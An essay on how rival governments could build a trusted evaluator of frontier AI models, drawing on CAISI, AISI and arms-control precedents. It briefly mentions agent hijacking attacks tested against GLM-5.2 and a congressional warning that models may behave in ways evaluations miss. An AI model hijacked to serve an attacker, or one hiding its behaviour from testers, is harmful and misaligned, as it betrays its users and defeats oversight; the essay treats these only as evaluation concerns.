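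CAISI took some care to treat the developer fairly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It used the settings recommended by Z.ai, a Beijing company, and a mathematics prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. Public hijacking attacks, which try to make an AI agent work for an attacker, never succeeded against GLM-5.2.

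The comparison of safeguards is easier to criticise. CAISI tested the American models through online services with their safety filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. It acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between an American service and a downloaded Chinese model, but it doesn't show whose online service is safer. A and B would have to specify whether their agreement was meant to limit risks from online services or from downloaded models.

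In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published results a week after its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

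The institutes say that K3's overall hacking score comes from this one set of 41 tasks, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models in the comparison, which averaged 76.2 per cent against K3's 32.2, are unnamed. Moonshot therefore could not repeat the comparison.

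These are real weaknesses, but they don't suggest that CAISI rigs its results. It said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The stronger objection is that American companies that have agreements with CAISI can have their models tested before release and fix the weaknesses it finds, while the weaknesses it finds in Chinese models appear in a public report.

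The centre may also be publishing less. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. But NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, so the centre does not seem to have stopped completely.

### How each side received the tests

Some of CAISI's findings concern politics rather than danger. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. The testing company Vals AI later put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found more mixed results, with some Chinese models criticising the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer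 with "Yes". Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it looks positive "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". That test may suit an American customer, but China would not accept it as a joint standard. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has no section on political views, which makes it a better template for A and B.

Beijing has mostly responded in public to a different American charge, that Chinese developers used distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's commerce ministry denies the charge about Kimi K3 and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. When the charge appeared again in an American intelligence advisory in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it a smear, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US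 distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

Chinese commentators have also treated American safety assessments as a weapon. An American think tank proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the think tank's report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), opens with a warning that such talk of threats is ultimately lobbying for the suppression of China.

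American politicians might not believe a favourable verdict on a Chinese model either. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared their spread to Huawei's and warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A lawmaker who believes this warning has little reason to accept a pass for a Chinese model, even from CAISI.

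### China's own testers

China has required official reviews for longer than the United States has. Since 2023, companies offering AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Carvao notes that this system also enforces political censorship. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the reviews do not cover those models.

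In July 2026 Chinese authorities were also building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It was aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers, which are quite different from help with biological weapons.

Outsiders can see little of what Chinese developers test. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models from nine leading companies. The companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only 9 by the time of launch. They may have done more tests in private, but American officials can't take into account results they haven't seen.

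The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, is the nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI and AISI. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has been more visible representing China in international discussions than testing models.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published its tests of American and Chinese models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, self-copying and deception. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk in each area. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

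The laboratory applied the same lines to both countries' models and did not present the results as a contest, so its framing was much less hostile than Lutnick's. But it had poorer access to the American companies' closed models, so those models' low scores are weaker evidence. The laboratory is also largely state-funded and builds its own models, including the InternLM series. Washington would object to that combination at least as strongly as Beijing objects to CAISI.

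### Joint tests without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has tried to make tests comparable across borders. China was not one of its founding members, which were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union.

In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model's answers strayed from a supplied text. Small differences in method changed the scores, even though everyone tested the same published model and no one wanted to cheat.

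The second exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English, and AI graders did not always agree with human ones. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, so the network was testing models in Chinese without a mainland Chinese institute taking part. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents and examined testing methods more than the models.

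The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI reports that it met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. None of the exercises had to determine whether a member had broken a promise, but they show how much ordinary disagreement A and B should expect before suspicion adds to it. A Chinese institute could join this kind of work at little risk, since anyone can already download the models.

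### How a side could gain control

An evaluator is captured when one party influences what it tests, finds or reports, and this can happen without a bribe. A government that provides the whole budget can cut it after an unwelcome finding, and the staff know this even if nobody threatens them. CAISI's $10 million a year would cover 20 engineers at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

Pay can also influence individual testers. Leklem and Maheshwari report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A tester who could earn several times as much at one of A's companies has a reason not to offend A. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years of service, which Leklem and Maheshwari say already drives expertise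 away. A similar limit at an AI evaluator would make every tester think about their next employer.

The obvious defence is a long ban on testers working for a tested company, but few good engineers would accept one without higher pay. Raising the salaries of 100 testers from $130,000 to $500,000 would increase the yearly cost from $13 million to $50 million, which two governments could easily afford. But the new salaries would still be lower than the best offers from industry. Testers who came from AI companies would also still have friends there, and might own shares in them.

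The tested company has leverage over the evaluator because it controls access. Where access is voluntary, a developer can respond to a harsh report by inviting a different evaluator next time, or by offering a few days of access instead of a month. An evaluator has only a handful of developers it could test, so losing several would leave it with little work. A treaty could give evaluators a right to access, which the higher assurance levels would require anyway. But A could still be slow to provide passwords, engineers and computing time, and it would be hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

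Intelligence services are harder to keep out of an evaluator than companies. They know the most about weapons and foreign hackers, so an evaluator wants their advice, but they also have the strongest reasons to look inside a rival's model. In Iraq, UNSCOM depended on intelligence agencies and could no longer show that it was working only for the UN. CAISI's formal ties to US intelligence agencies would raise the same doubt about any staff it lent to a joint body.

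The choice of tests may be the least visible way to influence an evaluation. If one side can decide which abilities count, how much effort testers spend on each and where to set the limit, it can shape the result without falsifying a score. The DeepSeek V4 results show how large the effect can be, with a gap of 2 points on some tests and 35 on others.

### Remedies, and the ones that cause deadlock

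Governments A and B could fund the evaluator in shares fixed by a formula, as UN members do, so that neither could use money to reward or punish a particular verdict. But governments sometimes withhold their dues. Suppose the evaluator costs $100 million a year and each side pays half. If A stops paying, the evaluator loses half its income. If the two had first put $200 million into a reserve that neither could withdraw, the reserve and B's payments would keep the evaluator fully funded for four years. A could then call the evaluator B's agent, because only B would still be paying, but that is better than letting A close it. Requiring both governments to approve each year's budget would let either one shut the evaluator down.

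Testers from A and B could work in mixed teams, see the same evidence and watch each other for misconduct. This protects the facts better than the verdict. If every member must sign, one loyal official on either side can block any finding. A chair from a third country would break the tie, but if A's member always votes to pass A's model and B's always votes to fail it, the chair alone decides, and both intelligence services would know whom to influence. It would be safer for the team to agree only on a record of what it did and what the model produced, and for the agreement between A and B to state beforehand which results count as a breach.

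If the two rivals could each reject any number of individual testers, as states can reject nuclear inspectors, almost no testers might be left. Suppose 200 qualified people apply, 80 from each rival and 40 from elsewhere. If each government rejects all the other's citizens, only the 40 remain. If each also rejects half of those 40, choosing independently, about 10 remain. If each government could instead reject only 20 people, without giving reasons, at least 160 would remain. Each could still exclude the people it feared most, but neither could stop the evaluator from working.

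The evaluator could publish its procedures, grading rules and computing budgets while keeping dangerous questions secret. It could also publish a hash of the questions before the test, so that neither side could accuse it of changing them. The rivals would still have to settle who chooses the questions. If both had to agree on every test, either could block an evaluation by objecting to the questions.

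The rivals could instead let each side add a fixed number of tests that the other can't remove, and count a model as over the limit if it exceeds the limit on any test. Neither side could then hide a bad result among easy tests. To keep either side from adding a test that every model fails, an older model that both already consider harmless would first have to pass each new test.

Two teams can repeat a test to catch errors, as long as their scores don't have to match exactly. CAISI's own report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's software, while its joint report with AISI two weeks later scored it at 24 per cent. Even friendly institutes can differ by that much, perhaps because of small changes in set-up. A and B should therefore decide in advance how large a difference to ignore and when to order a third run. If the rules let a model through whenever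 the teams disagree, A's team can clear any model by reporting a low score, and if disagreement blocks the release, B's team can block any model by reporting a high one.

Testers could have the right to attach a signed objection to a report, with contracts that stop their governments from recalling or dismissing them for it. They need this protection because speaking openly can carry risks. The former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press did so anonymously, to avoid repercussions for people still working there. An objection wouldn't block the verdict, so it couldn't cause deadlock.

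The value of a dissent depends on who makes it. If rival B's nominee objects every time rival A's model passes, the objections will soon lose their credibility. An objection from A's own nominee that the team had gone too easy on A's model would be far more credible. But that nominee would risk retaliation, because both governments would know who had signed the objection. A contract could protect the nominee's salary, but not their family at home.

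## Does it help to put the evaluator in a neutral country?

If the evaluator works in a third country, neither rival's police can search its offices or arrest a tester who has reported something unwelcome. Governments have given international organisations this kind of protection for decades. But the host country can't control which models A and B submit for testing, and it has little control over what their spies do.

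### What a host country can provide

Most simply, a neutral host country can let in people from both sides. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. An evaluator based in San Francisco or Shanghai could lose half its staff to similar refusals.

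A host can also give up some of its legal powers. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, governments may not search UN premises, confiscate UN property, or prosecute UN officials for what they say or do in their official work. With the same protection, an evaluator could ignore a lawsuit from a company whose model had failed, and no local court could make it hand over the computers that held the model.

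A neutral location helps mainly with impartiality. It helps a little with secrecy because immunity prevents a lawful seizure, but immunity doesn't stop spies, who are breaking the host's law anyway. It does almost nothing for competence or authenticity, since it doesn't help testers draw out a model's abilities or tell whether A has sent the real model.

### East and West near Vienna

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) has brought rivals together on neutral ground since the Cold War. US President Lyndon Johnson's government came up with the idea in 1966, and scientific bodies from 12 countries founded the institute in October 1972. IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* lists bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states among the founders. The institute was formally non-governmental, so East and West Germans could join before their governments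 had recognised each other.

McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, describes how the founders balanced the two sides. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget. An American would direct the institute and a Soviet official would chair its council. Decisions needed the support of three-quarters of the founding members, so either bloc could veto them.

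Neutrality was only one reason for choosing Austria. The Soviets liked Austria's neutrality, but academics surveyed by American planners ranked Vienna very low, and American negotiators doubted that the city could attract Western researchers. Austria won largely because it offered a cheaper site and exempted the institute from taxes and customs duties. France would have granted similar exemptions only through a treaty between governments, which the United States and West Germany refused to sign alongside East Germany.

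IIASA studied subjects such as energy, food and ecology, and did not inspect anything. Its founders had agreed from the start to avoid military questions, and in 1974 its council rejected a summer exercise on the law of the sea as too political. The institute did no secret research, partly to make it less attractive to spies, and its first director, Howard Raiffa, kept no confidential files and never locked his office. An AI evaluator could hardly be this open, because it would hold both countries' model weights and test questions about weapons.

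Even without secrets, the institute could not keep politics out. In 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet official at IIASA, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once to protect the institute. The following year the Reagan administration withdrew its support, citing Soviet abuse of the institute, a lack of reciprocity and martial law in Poland. Britain's Royal Society also left, and the Soviet Union nearly did.

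The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the American membership and raised $1.15 million for 1983, or 57 per cent of the dues. Washington restored its support after President George H. W. Bush intervened at the end of 1989. McDonald thinks the institute would have been much less likely to survive those years if the two superpowers had been its only members. This is a good argument for admitting other countries to an AI evaluator, but it applies mainly to funding. A private academy that paid a country's dues still couldn't give testers access to that country's models.

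### What Swiss neutrality could not guarantee

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines to foreign governments. American and German intelligence services became its joint owners in the 1970s, according to the Swiss government's *Stellungnahme* (2021). The company exported machines with encryption weak enough for its owners to break.

Swiss intelligence discovered this in 1993 and kept quiet. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the service collected technical details and customer lists so it could break the codes too. SecurityWeek reported that the Swiss government did not learn of the arrangement until late 2019. A neutral government may therefore be wrong when it sincerely promises that nobody is spying on an evaluator, and its own intelligence service may even be helping one of the rivals.

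The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tried to win trust by moving the processing of data from many of its foreign customers to Zurich, Switzerland, and opening one of its code-viewing centres there. The United States banned its antivirus and cybersecurity products anyway in June 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* acknowledges that Kaspersky stored North American users' data on Swiss servers. But the company's headquarters were in Moscow, its founder lived in Russia, and Russian law obliged it to help the security services. Employees in Russia could still access the company's systems. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing, but the bureau found that this would do little while those operations remained tied to Russia. The bureau based its decision on what Russia could make the company do, so proof of past good behaviour would not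 have been enough.

B could reason the same way about an evaluator in Geneva whose software came from engineers living in A. But antivirus software has deep access to its customers' computers and needs constant updates from its maker, while an evaluator can keep its test machines offline, let both sides examine them and destroy the parts that held secrets. B's officials could accept engineers from A under those conditions and still reject a product like Kaspersky's.

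### Four possible hosts

Singapore has made a particular effort to bring together AI safety researchers from rival countries. Its International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety first met in April 2025 and produced a shared list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 meeting drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The meeting's supporters included the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing.

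At that meeting Singapore also announced a scheme to accredit private firms that test AI systems. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency, was to launch it in the third quarter of 2026. The scheme grew out of a project that had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. It is for ordinary users of AI, such as hospitals, banks and employers. Singapore could learn a good deal about judging testers from the scheme, but a firm that can find faults in a bank's chatbot may know nothing about biological weapons.

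Both rivals would have objections to Singapore. Its AI safety institute has tested models with American and British partners in a network that China did not help to found, so Beijing might doubt its neutrality. Washington worries about smuggled chips, and Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

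Switzerland's main attraction is Geneva, where the UN has its European headquarters and diplomats from both countries already work. China would have the stronger objection, because American intelligence secretly co-owned the Swiss company Crypto AG. The United States might prefer Switzerland to Singapore, but the Kaspersky decision suggests that it would care more about who employed the staff and wrote the software than about where the evaluator was based.

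Nearly every country belongs to the UN, which already has legal immunities. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that every nation needs a say in governing AI. Both rivals might resist that principle if it meant telling more than 190 governments about their most secret models. The United States also rejects centralised international control of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025. Either rival could also veto any Security Council action after its own model failed.

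Guterres was speaking in Shanghai at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China promoted. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. The countries included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims, to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, are far broader than inspecting models.

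The United States would almost certainly refuse to let WAICO test American models. China's president, Xi Jinping, called its creation a major move by China, and Chinese authorities control who can enter the city where it is based. China would have the same objection to a new international body based in Washington, however independent its charter.

### Where the chips would come from

A shared testing centre would need powerful computers, and the best AI chips are American designs. IIASA's founders faced a similar problem in 1970, when Soviet negotiators hinted that they might not join unless the United States exempted the institute from its embargo on computer exports to the Soviet Union. McDonald recounts that the Americans did not take the hint seriously and the Soviets dropped it. An AI evaluator could not give up such an exemption as easily, because it can't run a model without the chips.

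New American export rules took effect on 19 November 2026. They are meant to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power abroad on chips they were not allowed to import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to an official opinion from 2009, which the government reaffirmed in 2014.

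Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832 units, so roughly 758 of these chips would reach the threshold.

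A testing centre might stay below that threshold with 500 H100s, which would total 7.9 million units and have 40 terabytes of memory, far more memory than it would need to hold one frontier model. It is also unclear whether testing a Chinese company's model would count as providing computing power to that company. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the calculation counts linked data centres together and that the rule still applies if a centre changes its use after the chips arrive. A centre that shared a building or network with a commercial cloud company could therefore exceed the threshold without buying another chip.

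Location also matters because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports, but B would hardly accept an American company as the owner of the test machines. Switzerland is not on the list. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. That would let it pressure any host that depends on American trade.

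Washington could grant the centre a licence, but an ordinary licence would leave one rival in control of the evaluator's equipment. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rivals' agreement would therefore need to guarantee the supply of chips, software and spare parts for as long as it lasted. Beijing would probably insist on such a guarantee, since China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

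The evaluator could also buy spare chips in advance. If 5 per cent of its 500 chips failed each year, 125 spares would last five years. At about $30,000 a chip, all 625 would cost less than $19 million. The staff could then replace broken machines without calling in the manufacturer's engineers, who might tamper with a machine that both sides had already checked. The evaluator would still need outside help with faults that affected every chip.

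Chinese chips would free the centre from American export controls on hardware, but the US government would distrust them. Using both Chinese and American chips would increase the risk of theft.

### A site in each country

A and B could instead build twin sites, so that the evaluator tests A's models in A and B's models in B with the same equipment and procedures. Neither state would have to send its models' weights abroad, which removes one of the strongest objections to a neutral centre. If A's model went to a third country, A would have to trust that country's guards, electricity supply and intelligence service as well as the evaluator.

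The chips would be easier to arrange than one might expect. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It belongs to the same generation as the H100 that Google used in its enclave pilot, so both sites could run the same secure tests on it. In January, Washington began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An outside laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States. Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, so Beijing might reject the offer for reasons unrelated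 to testing.

Twin sites make it easier for the host to interfere with a test. A would control the land, the power and the roads around its site, and could delay testers at the border or try to record their questions. The evaluator would have to guard an inner room, as in the trusted cluster described earlier. Testers would need legal protection in both countries, because either might otherwise arrest them as spies. The INF Treaty set a precedent by giving inspectors immunities like those of diplomats.

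Reciprocity would discourage some of this interference, because B could do the same at its own site. A neutral centre lacks this symmetry, because a state that walks out loses only its share of a building in another country. But reciprocity could also lead both states to close their sites over a single dispute.

Before each round of tests, the evaluator could run the same published open-weight model at both sites to check that they gave the same results. If the scores differed by more than the agreed margin, the staff would look for the fault before testing any secret model. This check would not detect tampering that began after the published model had finished, so the evaluator would have to guard the equipment throughout.

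A neutral country would still be useful for work that doesn't require secret weights. The evaluator could train its staff there, store its questions, choose test machines at random and hear complaints from both governments. Testers could also run joint trials there on open-weight models. The IAEA similarly has its headquarters in Vienna but inspects nuclear material wherever it is.

For closed models, twin sites look more promising than a single neutral centre, mainly because A and B would each keep physical control of their own weights. Twin sites would cost more, and both governments would have to keep admitting the testers. If A expelled the testers during a crisis, B would learn nothing about A's newest model, but the records of earlier tests would still be safe in the neutral office.

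## Who should see the results, and in how much detail?

Suppose the evaluator has tested A's new model and both governments accept that the test was sound. The model scored 640 out of 1,000, against a limit of 700. Somebody still has to decide what to tell B, other countries and the public. Publishing the prompts that worked would help anyone trying to make a pathogen. An exact score would show B how far A's companies had got, and news of a failed test could start a crisis. The evaluator could avoid these risks by announcing only a pass, but then B would have nothing to check. The earlier calculation showed that even a modest suspicion that A controls the evaluator makes a pass much less reassuring. Extra detail is useful mainly if it reduces that suspicion.

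The IAEA gives its members conclusions and keeps most of the underlying information confidential. Other international bodies have made different choices.

### Shared data, separate judgements

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring network anyway. The full plan has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

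The stations send their readings to Vienna, where analysts list the events they find, with times, places and sizes. Every state that has signed the treaty can get both the lists and the raw readings. The treaty leaves member states to judge whether a country has tested a bomb, so the organisation never declares that one has. A government that distrusts the analysts can have its own scientists analyse the raw readings.

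A dispute between the United States and China tested this arrangement in February 2026, when American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. An American official then pointed to a signal of magnitude 2.75 at a station in Kazakhstan. The organisation confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT that the network can reliably detect, and the data could not show what had caused them.

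Because the data was shared, nobody could plausibly claim that the monitoring organization in Vienna was hiding a recording, and the governments disagreed only about what the recording meant. An AI evaluator could share its scores, token budgets and machine logs in the same way. It would have to withhold some material, because a model's answers about pathogens might be dangerous in themselves, whereas a seismic record wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. States with few AI experts would also have to rely on somebody else's interpretation, as states without seismologists do now.

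### Naming culprits in Syria

In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a fact-finding mission for Syria that could report whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but not who. From 2015 a joint OPCW-UN team could name culprits, and it blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017.

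In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify culprits. Russia argued that this went beyond the convention and took over the Security Council's powers, and it opposed the budget for the work. In 2020 the new investigators attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force, and a year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

The worst dispute concerned Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. Inspectors first reached the site two weeks later, when Syrian forces and Russian military police controlled the town. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, was used as a weapon. Russia and Syria said that opponents of the Syrian government had staged the scene, and brought witnesses to The Hague who denied there had been a chemical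 attack.

Leaked documents then revealed disagreement inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked in Douma, thought it more likely that someone had placed the two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. Another former inspector complained that managers had cut important doubts from an interim report, including doubts about whether chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. An OPCW inquiry found in 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said they had not seen much of the later evidence.

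In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that gas from one had killed 43 people they identified by name. They had commissioned new studies from outside experts on the cylinders' impact and the victims' symptoms, and had looked into the theory that the attack was staged but found no evidence for it. After the Syrian government fell, several medics from Douma said its officials had pressured them into denying the attack. The evidence now points strongly to Syrian forces. But the OPCW could probably have defended its findings more easily if it had published the internal objections in 2019 and answered them, before the public learned of them from leaks.

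At first, the OPCW could report whether chemical weapons had been used without saying who used them. A and B's evaluator can't separate its findings from blame in this way. Everyone will know whose model it tested, so reporting a score above the limit amounts to accusing that side of exceeding it.

### How aviation audits became public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, checks how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its audits began in 1996 as a voluntary, confidential service. In 1999 ICAO made them compulsory and began giving summaries to other members. In 2006 national aviation chiefs agreed that ICAO should publish results for the states that consented and name those that had not consented by March 2008, which meant that refusing would also attract attention. Anyone can now look up a country's percentage scores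 in eight areas, but not the auditors' working notes.

When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits a government, that government sees a draft report, can comment on it and submits a plan for correcting the faults. In January 2015, ICAO auditors found serious problems in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights in March, after other governments had learned of the findings. ICAO published its warning in June, when the problems remained, and withdrew it in October 2017, after Thailand had recertified its airlines.

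ICAO is much more secretive about its audits of airport security, which began in 2002. It shares limited results with other governments but not with the public, since a list of an airport's weak points would help an attacker. A and B's evaluator could likewise publish more about some kinds of test than about others. But aviation is an easier case, because countries want foreign airlines to be safe and seldom treat an airline's maintenance record as a military secret.

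### Five levels of disclosure

A and B could choose among at least five levels of disclosure. The table shows what each level would mean when the evaluator tests A's model, and the two governments would swap roles for B's model.

| What the evaluator releases | What B learns | What A learns | How somebody could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that the test took place | When A submitted a model, and its hash | That the evaluator has finished | B could estimate how often A completes a new model; A could present the notice as approval |
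| Yes or no against the threshold | That the model is below the limit | The same | A could keep submitting altered versions until one passed; B could use a fail as propaganda |
| A score range, such as 600 to 650 | Roughly how close the model is to the limit | How much room it has left | B could track A's progress; A could adjust its next model to stay just below the limit |
| A full report to both governments | Scores by topic, methods, and examples of prompts and answers | The evaluator's methods and some of its questions | B could copy the methods or attack the model's weak points; A could train its next model for the test |
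| A public report | The same as from the full report | How other countries and customers react | Terrorists could use the dangerous examples; companies could use the scores in advertising |

Even score ranges can reveal how fast a rival is improving. Suppose one of A's models falls in the range 450 to 500 in January and its successor falls in the range 600 to 650 in September. Going by the middle of each range, A has gained 150 points in eight months, or about 19 a month, so B would expect A to reach the limit of 700 about four months later. With wider ranges of 300 to 500 and 500 to 700, the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to 400 points, and B could predict very little.

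At the second level, A might benefit from repeated attempts. If a model over the limit has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, three independent attempts give it a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9³). The evaluator should therefore tell B about every attempt. It should also report on a fixed date whatever the result, because if it announced only passes, B could interpret silence as a fail.

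Different readers should get different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give full reports to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version. Their recommendation does not address hostile governments, which should get less than a company's own board. It would be reasonable to give the public the verdict and the scope of the test, and to give both governments the score range and a record of what the testers tried. The evaluator would keep the dangerous questions, answers and prompts. If B doubted a result, a few of its specialists could read more at the test site without taking copies away, as nuclear inspectors do with sensitive drawings.

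In the kind of enclave Scher and Thiergart describe, the approved code could limit what information leaves, so A and B would not have to rely entirely on the evaluator's discretion.

### A secret discovery in December 2026

American companies and officials recently had to decide how much to reveal about a dangerous ability of unreleased models. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The offices named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

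On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

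American officials had known much longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The government asked the companies to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. VandeHei writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

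Outsiders soon began to infer what the announcements had omitted. The NSA had told operators which algorithms to look for in their systems. From that list, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (*Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, 2026) was less confident, because the NSA had already favored the same alternatives in earlier guidance. Readers could not tell from the public wording which of them was right. As Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) understood it, experts who knew the answer had promised to keep it secret.

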